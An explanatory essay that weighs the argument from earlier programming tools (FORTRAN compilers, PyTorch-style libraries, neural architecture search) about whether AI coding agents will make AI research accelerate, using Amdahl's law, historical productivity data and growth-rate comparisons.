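# Earlier programming tools as a guide to AI-driven AI research

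## What is the argument from earlier programming tools?

Programmers have always written software that makes programming easier, and people who build AI systems rely on it every day. Compilers, shared libraries and code autocomplete made people more productive, but no explosion of progress followed. The argument from earlier programming tools is that AI systems that write code by themselves look like the next tool in this series, so nobody should expect an explosion from them either.

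Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, made much of this argument in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy sees AI as an extension of computing and finds it hard to say where one ends and the other begins. In his view, code editors, compilers, search engines, autocomplete and coding agents are all part of one smooth speed-up, in which people hand over a little more of the low-level work each time. "We've been recursively self-improving and exploding for a long time," he said. He had looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in GDP figures and found no bump from either. He said each technology spread so slowly that its effect blended into the same growth of about 2% a year, and he expects the same of AI.

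Karpathy never set this out as a formal argument, and it was Patel who remarked that compilers and better languages "have not led to an explosion". Put together, the remarks of the two men give something like this:

1. Earlier tools raised the productivity of programmers and researchers a good deal.
2. None of them set off runaway progress.
3. Coding agents resemble those tools in the respects that matter.
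4. So people should not expect runaway progress from coding agents.

Runaway progress means progress whose growth rate keeps rising even though people, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. The argument relies on a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new case to predict it, so its conclusion is only probable even if every premise holds. The argument is also narrow enough that someone can accept it and still think agents will speed up AI research a great deal.

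Measurement can settle most of the argument's claims about the past. The claim that AI resembles earlier tools is harder to test, because someone must first decide which respects matter, and Karpathy's continuum does not show which ones do. Even if each tool differs only slightly from the one before, the series may still cross a threshold, as water warms smoothly until it boils. Patel thinks AI crosses such a threshold when it stops being an aid to labour and becomes labour itself. GDP is also too coarse a measure here, because an AI company could double the pace of its research without visibly changing national output for years.

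Karpathy's case also rested partly on what agents could do in the autumn of 2025. He had just written nanochat, a small clone of ChatGPT in about 8,000 lines of code, and had found agents of little use for it. They kept misreading code that departed from the usual patterns, so he mostly went back to autocomplete. Five months later he gave an agent a small language model and let it work on the training code, unsupervised, for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, and the same changes cut the training time of a larger model by 11%, as Fortune (2026) reported. The agent worked with only 630 lines of code, far fewer than a leading lab's training system contains, but Karpathy called the rest "just engineering" and predicted that every frontier lab would do the same, according to an earlier Fortune article (2026). In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to help launch a team that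 uses its Claude models to speed up research on pretraining, the huge training runs that give a model its core knowledge (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026).

This is consistent with the continuum, which allows for any amount of automation, but it weakens one reason he had in 2025 for placing agents so close to autocomplete on it.

### The tools

A compiler translates a program that people can read, written in a high-level language such as Fortran or C, into the instructions that a processor executes. Before compilers, programmers wrote those instructions themselves, either as raw numbers or in assembly language, a notation with roughly one line for each instruction. One line of a high-level language can stand for many instructions, and the programmer no longer has to keep track of where in the processor each number sits.

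A library is a collection of finished code that other programs can use. PyTorch, an open-source library for machine learning, automatically calculates how a small change to each of a neural network's parameters would affect the network's error. Researchers without such a library have to derive and program those calculations by hand.

AutoML (automated machine learning) is software that searches for good model designs or training settings. People decide which designs are allowed and what score to aim for, and the software tries candidates within those limits.

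Code autocomplete is an AI tool that suggests the next lines while a person types. The person accepts, edits or ignores each suggestion and still decides how the program fits together. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, start from a goal. They write code, run it, read the error messages and make corrections over many steps, without a person approving each one.

### Level gains and growth rates

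A good deal of confusion in this debate comes from mixing up three patterns that all count as "faster". A level gain is a one-time rise in how much a given amount of labour produces. A steady growth rate adds the same percentage every year. With a rising growth rate, that percentage increases over time. The table shows an invented series for each pattern, giving research output per year with the first year set at 100.

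| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level gain (one doubling) | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Steady growth rate (20% a year) | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 | 207 | 516 |
| Rising growth rate (10%, then 20%, then 30%, and so on) | 100 | 110 | 132 | 172 | 240 | 3,352 |

In the fifth year the three are still fairly close, and in the third year the level gain is well ahead. An observer with only a few years of data could easily mistake one for another.

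Level gains can also add up. If a new tool arrives every year and raises output by a fifth, the gains produce the steady series without any single tool standing out. Karpathy expects something close to this from AI itself, with data, hardware, software and algorithms all improving together and none of them dominant: "Everything plus 20%." The rising series requires each gain to be larger than the last or to arrive sooner, and earlier tools could be very useful without meeting that condition. People disagree about whether a better coding agent brings the next improvement forward by enough to meet it.

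Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call runaway progress "self-sustaining acceleration", and their definition likewise holds outside inputs fixed. This condition matters a lot in practice because those inputs have been growing. They cite an estimate that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the companies were also adding chips quickly. If a lab triples its staff and its output then triples, the increase is not evidence of feedback.

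Runaway progress need not be infinite. In the bottom row of the table, the growth rate rises for ever, yet output is finite in every year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes such growth, which is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote, as an important and neglected class. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for the more extreme case in which AI capabilities reach infinity in finite time. Showing that infinite capabilities are implausible therefore does not show that accelerating progress is implausible.

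### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. This idea was later called "recursive self-improvement", and *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces how the term's meaning has shifted from one writer to the next. A research note from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, sorts the current uses into three categories.

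In its loosest sense, the term covers any case where a technology helps improve itself. METR places Karpathy's use of the term here, which is how he can say that the process has gone on for decades. Engineers used compilers to write better compilers, and they now use language models to build the next language models. The trouble with this sense is that it is too broad. It would include a blacksmith who uses an old hammer to forge a better one, and Cunningham and colleagues observe that it could apply to nearly any technology in human history.

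Other writers require the feedback to be strong enough to make growth accelerate. A third group requires full autonomy. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (Anthropic, June 2026), reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Favaro and Clark add, "We are not there yet." Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has elsewhere called this the "maximalist" version, as opposed to a "prosaic" one in which the productivity of AI labs compounds.

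So Karpathy's statement that recursive self-improvement is decades old does not conflict with Favaro and Clark's statement that it has not begun. Full autonomy also does not guarantee acceleration. A lab with no people in it would still slow down if each new idea were sufficiently harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues raise this objection to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their own analysis and ask only how strong the feedback is.

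Clearer terms would not settle the disagreement, though. Karpathy and Patel debated this point using growth rates and still disagreed. Karpathy expects the economy to keep growing at 2% a year with AI. Patel expects AI that replaces human workers outright to push growth far higher, perhaps to 20%, and points out that growth has already jumped once, from about 0.2% to 2% a year around the Industrial Revolution. Karpathy was suspicious of the older figures.

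### Amdahl's law

One reason to expect a level gain from a tool, even a spectacular tool, is that it speeds up only part of the job. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made the point in 1967 about machines with many processors, and it carries over to people:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In this formula, p is the share of the original working time spent on tasks the tool speeds up, and s is how many times faster those tasks become. Suppose that writing code takes half of a researcher's week and an agent makes it ten times faster. Then p is 0.5, s is 10, and the overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times. Even if the agent wrote code instantly, the speedup would only be 2 times, because the rest of the work would take as long as before.

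Something like this seems to be happening inside Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, and human attention had become the bottleneck on what the agents could deliver. Even non-technical staff would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produced.

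However, the formula assumes a fixed list of tasks, and people choose different tasks when a tool makes some of them easier. Researchers who can get code with almost no effort may run experiments they would once have skipped. Some of those experiments will be worth running, but many will not. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay about one of Anthropic's models, therefore suggests correcting estimates of acceleration for low-value tasks that people take on only because AI makes them easy.

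The more important question is whether p stays fixed. If a tool affects half of the work, it can at most double the overall speed. The ceiling rises to tenfold if the tool affects nine tenths of the work, and to a hundredfold at 99%. Even a much better compiler only translates code and does not choose the next experiment. But if agents keep taking on more of the researcher's job, the ceiling will keep rising. The law would then be a weaker argument for modest gains, and it would be important to track closely how much of the work is left to humans. A high ceiling alone would still not produce runaway progress, which depends on how strongly each improvement in AI feeds into the next.

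### Why the answer matters for timing

Many forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, depend on AI speeding up its own development. The invented series in the table illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose that transformative AI needs research that would take thirty years at the first year's rate. The level gain cuts that to sixteen years, while steady growth gets there in the eleventh year and the rising growth rate in the ninth. If the research would take a hundred years at the first year's rate, the level gain cuts that to 51 years, while steady growth gets there in the seventeenth year and the rising growth rate in the eleventh. Whether growth continues after the first jump therefore matters more when the goal is further off. But the level gain alone nearly halves the wait, so the argument from earlier tools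 could be entirely right and transformative AI could still arrive much sooner than it would have without agents.

AI forecasters' timelines do depend on this. The timelines in Redwood Research's essay would be substantially shorter if AI turned out to be already making researchers much more productive than the essay assumes. In 2025, Karpathy already used agents daily but thought agents that could do the work of an employee or an intern were about a decade away. He agreed that his timelines were long partly because models at the time were weak at writing code nobody had written before. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, now expects AI to automate AI research from end to end, and thinks what comes after would be nearly impossible to forecast.

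There is already some evidence of a faster pace in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), as summarized in Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The assessment estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as they would previously have done in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to AI assistance in developing code. That is a larger effect than most earlier programming tools could be credited with, but a single doubling is consistent with either a one-time gain or the beginning of a rising growth rate.

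## How much did compilers and high-level languages raise programmers' output?

The compiler is the oldest tool in Karpathy's series, and it probably saved programmers more work than any other. John Backus, who led the team that built the FORTRAN compiler at IBM, proposed the project to his boss in late 1953, largely to save money. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalled that the programmers at a computer centre usually cost at least as much as the computer, and that debugging took up between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. If a centre spent equal sums on people and on its machine, and debugging took up half of the machine's time, three quarters of the budget would go on writing and debugging programs. Backus expected this share to rise as computers got cheaper.

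In 1957, when the compiler was finished, *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, by Backus, Beeber and colleagues, put the share slightly lower, attributing about two thirds of the cost of solving a typical scientific or engineering problem on a large computer to preparing the problem for the machine. It also reported that planning, writing and debugging the program usually took more than 90% of the elapsed time.

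The potential savings were large, but few programmers believed a tool would achieve them. Earlier "automatic programming" systems had slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten. Backus's group thought users might well reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones. The group treated language design as the easy part and put most of its effort into making the translated programs efficient.

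### What the compiler took over

Take the FORTRAN statement `X = A + B*C`, which multiplies B by C, adds A and stores the result as X. Sheridan, in *The Arithmetic Translator-Compiler of the IBM FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, set out the translation rules. Under those rules this line becomes four instructions for the IBM 704, the computer for which the team wrote FORTRAN:

| Instruction | Effect |
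|---|---|
| LDQ B | Load B into the register used for multiplying |
| FMP C | Multiply it by C, leaving the product in the accumulator |
| FAD A | Add A to the accumulator |
| STO X | Store the accumulator's contents in memory as X |

An assembly programmer had to write all four instructions. To produce them, the compiler had to work out that the multiplication comes first, although the plus sign appears first in the line. It put more parentheses around a plus sign than around a multiplication sign, which turned the formula into `(((A))) + (((B)) * ((C)))` and so fixed the order. The product was already in the accumulator when the addition began, so the compiler could leave out the two instructions that would have saved it to memory and loaded A.

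The compiler saved programmers more work on loops and tables of numbers. The 704 had only three index registers, which kept track of the program's position in a table, and assigning them by hand was tedious. The compiler first produced a program for an imaginary machine with unlimited index registers. It then simulated the program to estimate which parts would run most often, and assigned the three real registers to minimize the time wasted in the busiest parts. Backus recalled that some of the resulting code astonished the team, who would not have thought of writing it themselves.

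Programmers using the FORTRAN compiler no longer needed to know the machine's language, but they still had to supply the method for solving the problem. IBM's *Programmers Primer for FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (1957) illustrates this with the quadratic equation 3x² + 1.7x − 31.92 = 0. A programmer could not simply give the 704 this equation and tell it to find the roots. The programmer had to know the formula for the roots and write it as a FORTRAN statement.

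### What the first users gained

In a 1954 preliminary report, Backus's group wrote that FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Backus later admitted that the first version checked programs poorly for errors because the group had been so optimistic. They had also told customers that the compiler would take about six months, but it took more than two years. By 1957 they described a more modest aim of cutting coding and debugging by more than four-fifths.

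Backus and colleagues, who developed FORTRAN, described one job in some detail. After a one-day course, a programmer wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours, and the compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The programmer found and fixed the program's one error. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. With eight-hour days, that is a sixfold saving, not counting debugging. Backus and colleagues warned that a single job is seldom a good measure, particularly when the makers of the system choose it. Across a wider set of early programs, they estimated that FORTRAN cut coding time by a factor of about 4 to 20, but said the saving was hard to estimate accurately.

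General Motors' experience with FORTRAN is more useful evidence because the company had no compiler to sell. George Ryckman supervised computer operations at its research laboratories when FORTRAN arrived. His *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* reports that studies there found FORTRAN cut programming and coding effort by a factor of 5 to 10 compared with assembly language. That figure excludes time spent formulating and analysing the problem. The cost of a typical programming assignment, counting both people and computer time, fell by a factor of only 2½.

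Amdahl's law shows how both figures could be true. Suppose that FORTRAN made the work behind 70% of the cost seven times as efficient. The overall gain would be 1 / (0.3 + 0.7/7), or 2.5. The table gives the overall gain for other values. Its rows cover shares of the cost from the two thirds in the 1957 paper to Backus's three quarters, and its first three columns of results cover Ryckman's range.

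| Share of cost affected | 5 times less effort | 7 times less | 10 times less | No effort at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Three quarters | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The fit is suspiciously good and is only an illustration, because Ryckman's factor of 5 to 10 measures people's effort, his figure of 2.5 also includes computer time, and neither of the shares comes from General Motors. FORTRAN also used extra computer time, because the computer had to translate each program before running it and again after each correction. With the first version, programs of more than 300 to 400 statements were usually too expensive to compile, test and recompile.

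Even so, a cost reduction of 2.5 to 1 is a large gain for a single tool. The ratio is higher than the doubling in pace that METR estimated for Anthropic in October 2026, though it measures the cost of a programming job, while METR's estimate concerns the speed of a whole research programme.

Ryckman estimated that the workload at General Motors also grew at least three times as fast as it would have if the existing programmers had kept working in assembly language. Within eight months, FORTRAN made up 40% of the computer's load, much of it from people outside the programming group, for whom programming had become easy enough to learn. By the autumn of 1958, the FORTRAN compiler was producing more than half of the instructions for the 66 or so IBM 704s then in use.

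This is the only figure in the FORTRAN record that looks like a change in growth rate rather than a one-time gain, so it deserves some suspicion. Workload measures how busy the computer is, not how much useful work it does, and every compilation added to the load. The extra growth also depended on new users and on old programs waiting for conversion, both of which were limited. FORTRAN eventually reached virtually 100% of the laboratories' computing. By then, Ryckman said, programs had become so much larger and more complex that nobody could compare them directly with the old ones. People had used part of the gain to write more ambitious programs, so the gain was real but very hard to measure.

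### Essential and accidental difficulty

Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, gave a general reason in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) to doubt that another tool could raise programmers' output as much as high-level languages had. He used terms from Aristotle to divide the difficulty of making software into essential and accidental. Essential difficulty belongs to the software itself, because someone has to decide what data the program will hold, how its parts will interact and what should happen in every odd case. Accidental (meaning incidental) difficulty comes from the means of expressing those decisions, such as a clumsy notation, a shortage of memory or a long wait for the machine. For example, a payroll program has to follow the tax rules in any language, but only an assembly programmer has to worry about which register holds the salary.

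Brooks thought the big gains of the past had all come from removing accidental difficulty. He ranked high-level languages first among them, and wrote that most observers credited them with "at least a factor of five in productivity". He cited no measurement, but his figure is close to the lower end of what General Motors found for coding effort and twice what it found for cost. If the factor of five applied to the whole job, then by Amdahl's law high-level languages must have removed at least four fifths of all the work, and later tools could not remove that work again. A share that large is possible for the 1950s, since Backus and colleagues had noted that making a general plan was often a small job compared with working out the machine procedures.

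Brooks forecast that no single development in technology or management would improve productivity, reliability or simplicity tenfold within a decade. Even a tool that eliminated all accidental work could bring a tenfold gain only if such work made up more than nine tenths of what software engineers still did, as in Amdahl's law. Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of their time. If so, removing everything else would less than double output.

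Brooks applied the same reasoning to the artificial intelligence of his day. He thought better ways of expressing a program would bring only marginal gains, because the hard part was "deciding what to say, not saying it". He had some hopes for expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, because they could pass on the habits of the best programmers to the rest. He was less impressed by "automatic programming", which still meant generating a program from a statement of the problem. He agreed with the software engineer David Parnas that the term had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than was available at the time. In most cases a person still had to specify how to solve the problem, just as the beginner with the quadratic equation did in 1957. Brooks could hardly have judged from the systems of 1986 whether a coding agent would get past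 that limit.

Brooks's forecast was also narrower than its reputation suggests. He expected a disciplined effort across many innovations to bring a tenfold improvement eventually. Separate one-time gains would add up to steady growth, a pattern similar to Karpathy's "everything plus 20%".

The weak point in the argument is that it depends on how much of the remaining work was accidental, which Brooks had not measured. He introduced his figure with the words "If, as I believe". Backus had drawn a very different lesson from the same history. He thought conventional languages, including his own, were still very weak aids to programming and put "enormous, unnecessary intellectual roadblocks" in the way of thinking about programs. In Brooks's terms, Backus believed plenty of accidental difficulty was left. He expected another revolution once there was a far more powerful kind of language and a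 way to run it at not much greater cost than existing ones.

### Later languages and better compilers

If Brooks was right, switching from one high-level language to another should matter much less than the original move away from assembly. The direct evidence is thin but points that way. *An empirical comparison of C, C++, Java, Perl, Python, Rexx, and Tcl* (Prechelt, 2000) compared 80 versions of one program, written by 74 programmers, that manipulated text and searched a dictionary. Scripting languages such as Python and Perl, which leave more of the bookkeeping to the machine, were more productive for this task than C, C++ or Java. But the differences between languages tended to be smaller than the differences between programmers who used the same language.

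Prechelt called the comparison a quasi-experiment because the programmers chose their own languages, and those who chose Python may have differed from those who chose C++. The volunteers who used scripting languages reported their own working time. Prechelt's call for volunteers, *My language is "better" than your language!?* (1999), asked them to be honest because there was "no point in cheating". A small program written by one person may also be a poor guide to a system that a team maintains for years.

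Data from commercial projects show even less effect. QSM, a company that helps clients estimate software projects, has collected records of finished projects since 1978. Its *Long Term Trends in Software Development* reports no strong relationship between the language used and the time or effort a project took. QSM suggests that team experience, schedule pressure and the complexity of the application matter more, and that many projects mix several languages anyway. The most common languages in the data are Java and COBOL, so QSM is mainly comparing high-level languages with one another, which does not contradict the General Motors figures.

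Compilers kept improving, and their effect on how fast programs run is easier to measure. In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher, estimated that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. He based this rough estimate on the assumptions that compiler optimisations make a program about four times as fast and that people had been working on them for about 36 years. That is two doublings in 36 years, or roughly 4% a year.

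Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, tested the estimate by comparing standard benchmark programs with the compiler's optimisations switched on and off. Optimisation made ordinary programs 3.3 times as fast on average and scientific programs 8.1 times as fast. Scott calculated that these gains came to about 2.8% and 4.9% a year over the 45 years since 1955. Hardware was improving by about 60% a year. The test covered only one type of workstation, and it may understate what compilers had achieved because the compiler still used some good techniques with optimisation switched off.

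An average over 45 years can also hide uneven progress. According to Backus, no compiler matched the first FORTRAN compiler's treatment of loops and tables until the middle or late 1960s. In that area at least, users got a large gain at the start and then waited about a decade for the next one. Compiling a compiler with itself could also do little to speed up progress, because it makes the compiler faster only the first time.

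Proebsting suggested that researchers might do better to work on programmer productivity instead of compiler optimisation. In reply, Computational Complexity's *Moore's Law of Code Optimization* (2015) points out that even gains of 3 to 4% a year can save a great deal of time and energy. The two goals are also connected. Scott cites the computer scientist Bill Pugh's argument that optimisation is especially useful when it lets programmers use convenient language features without slowing their programs. FORTRAN had depended on this, since programmers would probably not have accepted an easier language if it had made their programs much slower.

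### Software productivity since 1978

The long-run data cover whole projects, so they should reflect every tool programmers adopted and everything else that changed. Premraj, Kitchenham and colleagues, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time*, studied 602 Finnish projects from 1978 to 2003. They measured output in function points, which score a program by what it does for its users rather than by its length. Average output was 0.177 function points per hour for projects from 1978 to 1994 and 0.233 for those from 1997 onwards, an increase of about a third. The midpoints of the two periods are 14 years apart, so this is roughly 2% a year.

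Productivity rose until the early 1990s, fell until about 1997 and then recovered gently. It roughly doubled in banking but hardly changed in manufacturing. Differences between companies explained 26% of the variation between projects, while the year explained only 8%. The effect of a better tool that reached every company at the same time would be hard to detect in data like these. The data also include very few projects from the early years, and none from 1979 to 1981 or from 1984.

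QSM's much larger sample, of more than 10,000 business projects since 1980, shows even less improvement. Its productivity index, which combines a project's size, effort and duration, peaked in the 1990s and has been essentially flat since 2000. The average project now delivers 59% fewer function points than in the 1980s for about half the effort, so output per hour has, if anything, fallen. *Has Software Productivity Declined Over Time?*, a separate QSM study of about 1,000 business systems from 1996 to 2011, found that both QSM's index and function points per person-month fell on average.

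The Finnish and QSM data therefore disagree about whether productivity was rising or falling around the turn of the century. But neither shows anything close to a tenfold gain in the decade after 1986, so Brooks's forecast seems to have held for ordinary business software. Neither shows accelerating growth either. This supports the claim that earlier tools did not set off runaway progress, but the measures are so poor that the support is weaker than the number of projects suggests.

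Lines of code are the most obvious measure of output, but a poor one. The programmer with the 47 FORTRAN statements wrote about 12 lines an hour. Coding the same job by hand would have taken 1,000 instructions over three eight-hour days, or about 42 lines an hour. Measured in lines of code, FORTRAN would appear to have cut productivity by more than two thirds, even though the job took about 4 hours instead of 24.

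Function points avoid this problem, but they do not capture everything that makes software hard to build. QSM's business systems, for example, now have to work with more platforms and with one another. A team could deliver as many function points per hour as its predecessors while producing much better software. Larger projects also tend to score higher on productivity, so the move to smaller releases since the 1980s would lower the average even if programmers were just as efficient.

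The samples are not random either. Companies choose which projects to submit, and failed or cancelled projects often have no usable records, as QSM notes in *An Analysis of Function Point Trends*. Many companies never collected the data. Object-oriented programming, which organises a program around reusable units of data and code, was among the most promising methods of Brooks's day, but *Productivity Analysis of Object-Oriented Software* (1999) found that many organisations might have only anecdotal evidence of whether it had made them more productive.

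The most serious omission is probably the code that programmers avoided writing by reusing or buying software. QSM's measure of size counts only new and modified code, so it leaves out the existing parts a team builds into its system. Brooks thought that buying software instead of building it was the most profound long-run trend in the field, since a program's users share its cost. In 1960 the buyer of a $2 million computer might pay another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. By the 1980s, the buyer of a $50,000 office machine bought a standard package and changed the payroll procedures to fit it. That avoided almost all of the programming, but a database of programming projects would not record the saving.

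## Did shared libraries and automated model search speed up machine-learning research?

Records of programming projects leave out reused code, and machine-learning researchers reuse a lot of it. Writing a shared library takes the same effort however many teams use it. If code takes a month to write and a thousand teams need it, sharing it saves 999 months of work, minus the time the teams spend learning to use it.

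### Automatic differentiation

The most valuable feature of these libraries for machine-learning researchers was probably automatic differentiation. PyTorch and similar libraries use it to calculate the gradient, which shows which way to adjust each of a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error. Researchers who derived the gradient by hand had to redo part of the derivation whenever they changed the network's design.

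A function called Swish shows the work involved on a small scale. Swish is an activation function, a simple formula that a network applies to the numbers passing between its layers. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, define it as

f(x) = x · σ(βx), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and β is a constant or one more adjustable parameter. Without a library, a researcher who wants to try Swish also has to derive and program its slope:

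f′(x) = σ(βx) + βx · σ(βx) · (1 − σ(βx))

With Google's TensorFlow library, the researcher only has to type `x * tf.sigmoid(beta * x)`. The library splits the formula into elementary steps whose slope formulas are built in. The table shows these steps for x = 2 and β = 1.

| Step | Result | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| a = β · x | 2 | 1 per unit of x |
| s = σ(a) | 0.881 | 0.105 per unit of a |
| f = x · s | 1.762 | 2 per unit of s, and 0.881 per unit of x |

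The library then works backwards from the last step, multiplying the slopes along each route from f to x. The route through s and a gives 2 × 0.105 × 1, or 0.210, and the direct route gives 0.881. Their sum is 1.091, which matches the result of the handwritten formula. The same procedure works for a network with billions of parameters, and a single backward pass produces the whole gradient.

Researchers at the University of Montreal brought this method to many of their colleagues with Theano, a library introduced around 2010. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook followed with PyTorch about a year later. Theano and early versions of TensorFlow required users to describe the whole calculation before running any of it. PyTorch records the steps while an ordinary Python program runs, which makes mistakes easier to find.

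In Brooks's terms, deriving gradients was accidental difficulty, and these libraries removed nearly all of it. Calculating the overall speedup with Amdahl's law would require knowing what share of their time researchers used to spend deriving gradients, but no such figure seems to exist.

### What open-source software is worth

*The Value of Open Source Software* (Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, 2024) estimates the value of open-source software as a whole, meaning software that anyone may use and modify for free. By its estimates, as reported by The Stack, writing the most widely used open-source software again would cost $4.15 billion, while that software is worth as much as $8.8 trillion to the companies that use it.

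Both figures come from one method, which *Code for Free, Worth Trillions* (2025) summarises. The three economists used one data set of open-source components inside companies' products and another of the software that runs websites. They estimated the labour needed for each program from its lines of code, using a standard cost model, COCOMO II, and priced that labour using wages from around the world. The total is in the billions if each program is paid for once, and in the trillions if every company that uses a program has to pay for it again. On the second basis, companies would have spent $12.2 trillion on software in 2020 instead of $3.4 trillion, or about 3.5 times as much.

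The larger figure is about 2,100 times the smaller one, which roughly indicates how often companies reuse the same code. But it is calculated as if every company would write its own copy without open source. Many would surely buy a commercial product, share the cost with others or do without. Lines of code are also an awkward measure here, as they were for FORTRAN. The result is sensitive to its assumptions, and the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

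Even at face value, this is a large gain in level that built up slowly. A factor of 3.6 over the 29 years from the first release of Linux in 1991 to 2020 is about 4.5% a year.

The estimate also tells us little about machine learning. According to heise online's *Harvard study*, more than $5 trillion of the value to users comes from software in Go, a language popular for servers and networks. Most machine-learning researchers work in Python, but rewriting the Python software would cost only about $55 million. The same article reports that about 5% of developers created more than 90% of the value on either measure, so a few people's work saved labour for a great many others.

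There is little direct evidence that the libraries raised the output of machine-learning research. Nobody seems to have compared the effort that similar projects took with and without PyTorch, as General Motors did for FORTRAN. The number of machine-learning papers grew enormously after 2015, but so did the number of researchers, their budgets and their supply of chips. A fair comparison would be hard now, because almost everyone in the field uses such a library.

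Better evidence comes from projects that nobody would have attempted by hand. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) used a program to build and train about 25,000 variants of a language model, and TensorFlow computed a separate gradient for each. Deriving those gradients by hand, at one a day, would have taken a team 68 years. In this case at least, the library made another kind of tool possible, automated model search, as well as speeding up existing work.

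### How architecture search works

Hopes were high for automated machine learning, or AutoML. One branch of it, neural architecture search (NAS), looks for network designs. Even "NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard", one of the most damaging critiques of AutoML, said that NAS promised to change the field as much as image-recognition networks had in 2012.

The experiment that set off this enthusiasm came from two researchers at Google. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a network that could sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, into ten categories such as cats and lorries. Their search worked as follows:

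1. People defined a search space. In each layer, the network slides small pattern detectors called filters across the image. The filters could be 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels high and 1, 3, 5 or 7 wide, and a layer could have 24, 36, 48 or 64 of them. That makes 64 options for one layer and about 10^27 for a network of 15 layers, even before counting the possible connections between layers.
2. A controller proposed a design. The controller was a small neural network that picked the settings one at a time, with each pick affecting the odds of the next.
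3. The system built the proposed network, trained it on 45,000 images and scored it on another 5,000.
4. The score changed the controller's odds, and the controller proposed again.

In the last step, the system changed the controller's parameters in proportion to

(R − b) × gradient of log P(design)

where R is the reward, b is a running average of earlier results and P(design) is the probability that the controller gave to the design it had just proposed. Zoph and Le used the cube of a design's accuracy as its reward. Suppose the running average is 0.80. A design with 94% accuracy earns 0.94³, or 0.83, so the controller becomes more likely to make those choices again. A design with 92% accuracy earns 0.78, so the controller becomes less likely to repeat them.

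The search tested 12,800 designs, training 800 at a time on 800 GPUs, the chips people usually use to train neural networks. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) gives its duration as 28 days, which is 22,400 GPU-days, or about 61 years on a single chip. A survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), gives two weeks, which would halve the computing time.

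The best network from the search misclassified 3.65% of the test images. DenseNet, designed by human researchers, had achieved 3.74%, and an improved version of it 3.46%. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the network classified nine more correctly than the original DenseNet and 19 fewer than the improved version. Zoph and Le also did some of the work by hand. They specified where the controller could shrink the image, tuned the training settings of the winning design and then added 40 filters to every layer. The extra filters alone cut the error from 4.47% to 3.65%.

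The first big search found designs roughly as good as the best human ones, but at great expense. The result was still impressive because the search started with no examples of good designs. According to the survey, it drew substantial media attention and revived the field.

### Was the search any better than chance?

A controller is worth having only if it finds better designs than random guessing. In a second experiment on language, Zoph and Le found that theirs clearly did. The advantage shrank as people got better at choosing the options to search.

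Zoph and colleagues (2017) switched from searching for a whole network to searching for a small building block, called a cell. They stacked copies of the cell in a layout they had fixed by hand, and chose the 13 operations it could contain because these were common in earlier work. The search took four days on 500 GPUs. Its best result, NASNet, reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger and harder image test than CIFAR-10. That was 1.2 percentage points above the best published human design, with 28% less computation. This is one of AutoML's clearest successes, but when Zoph and colleagues replaced the controller with random choices from the same options, the results on CIFAR-10 were only slightly worse.

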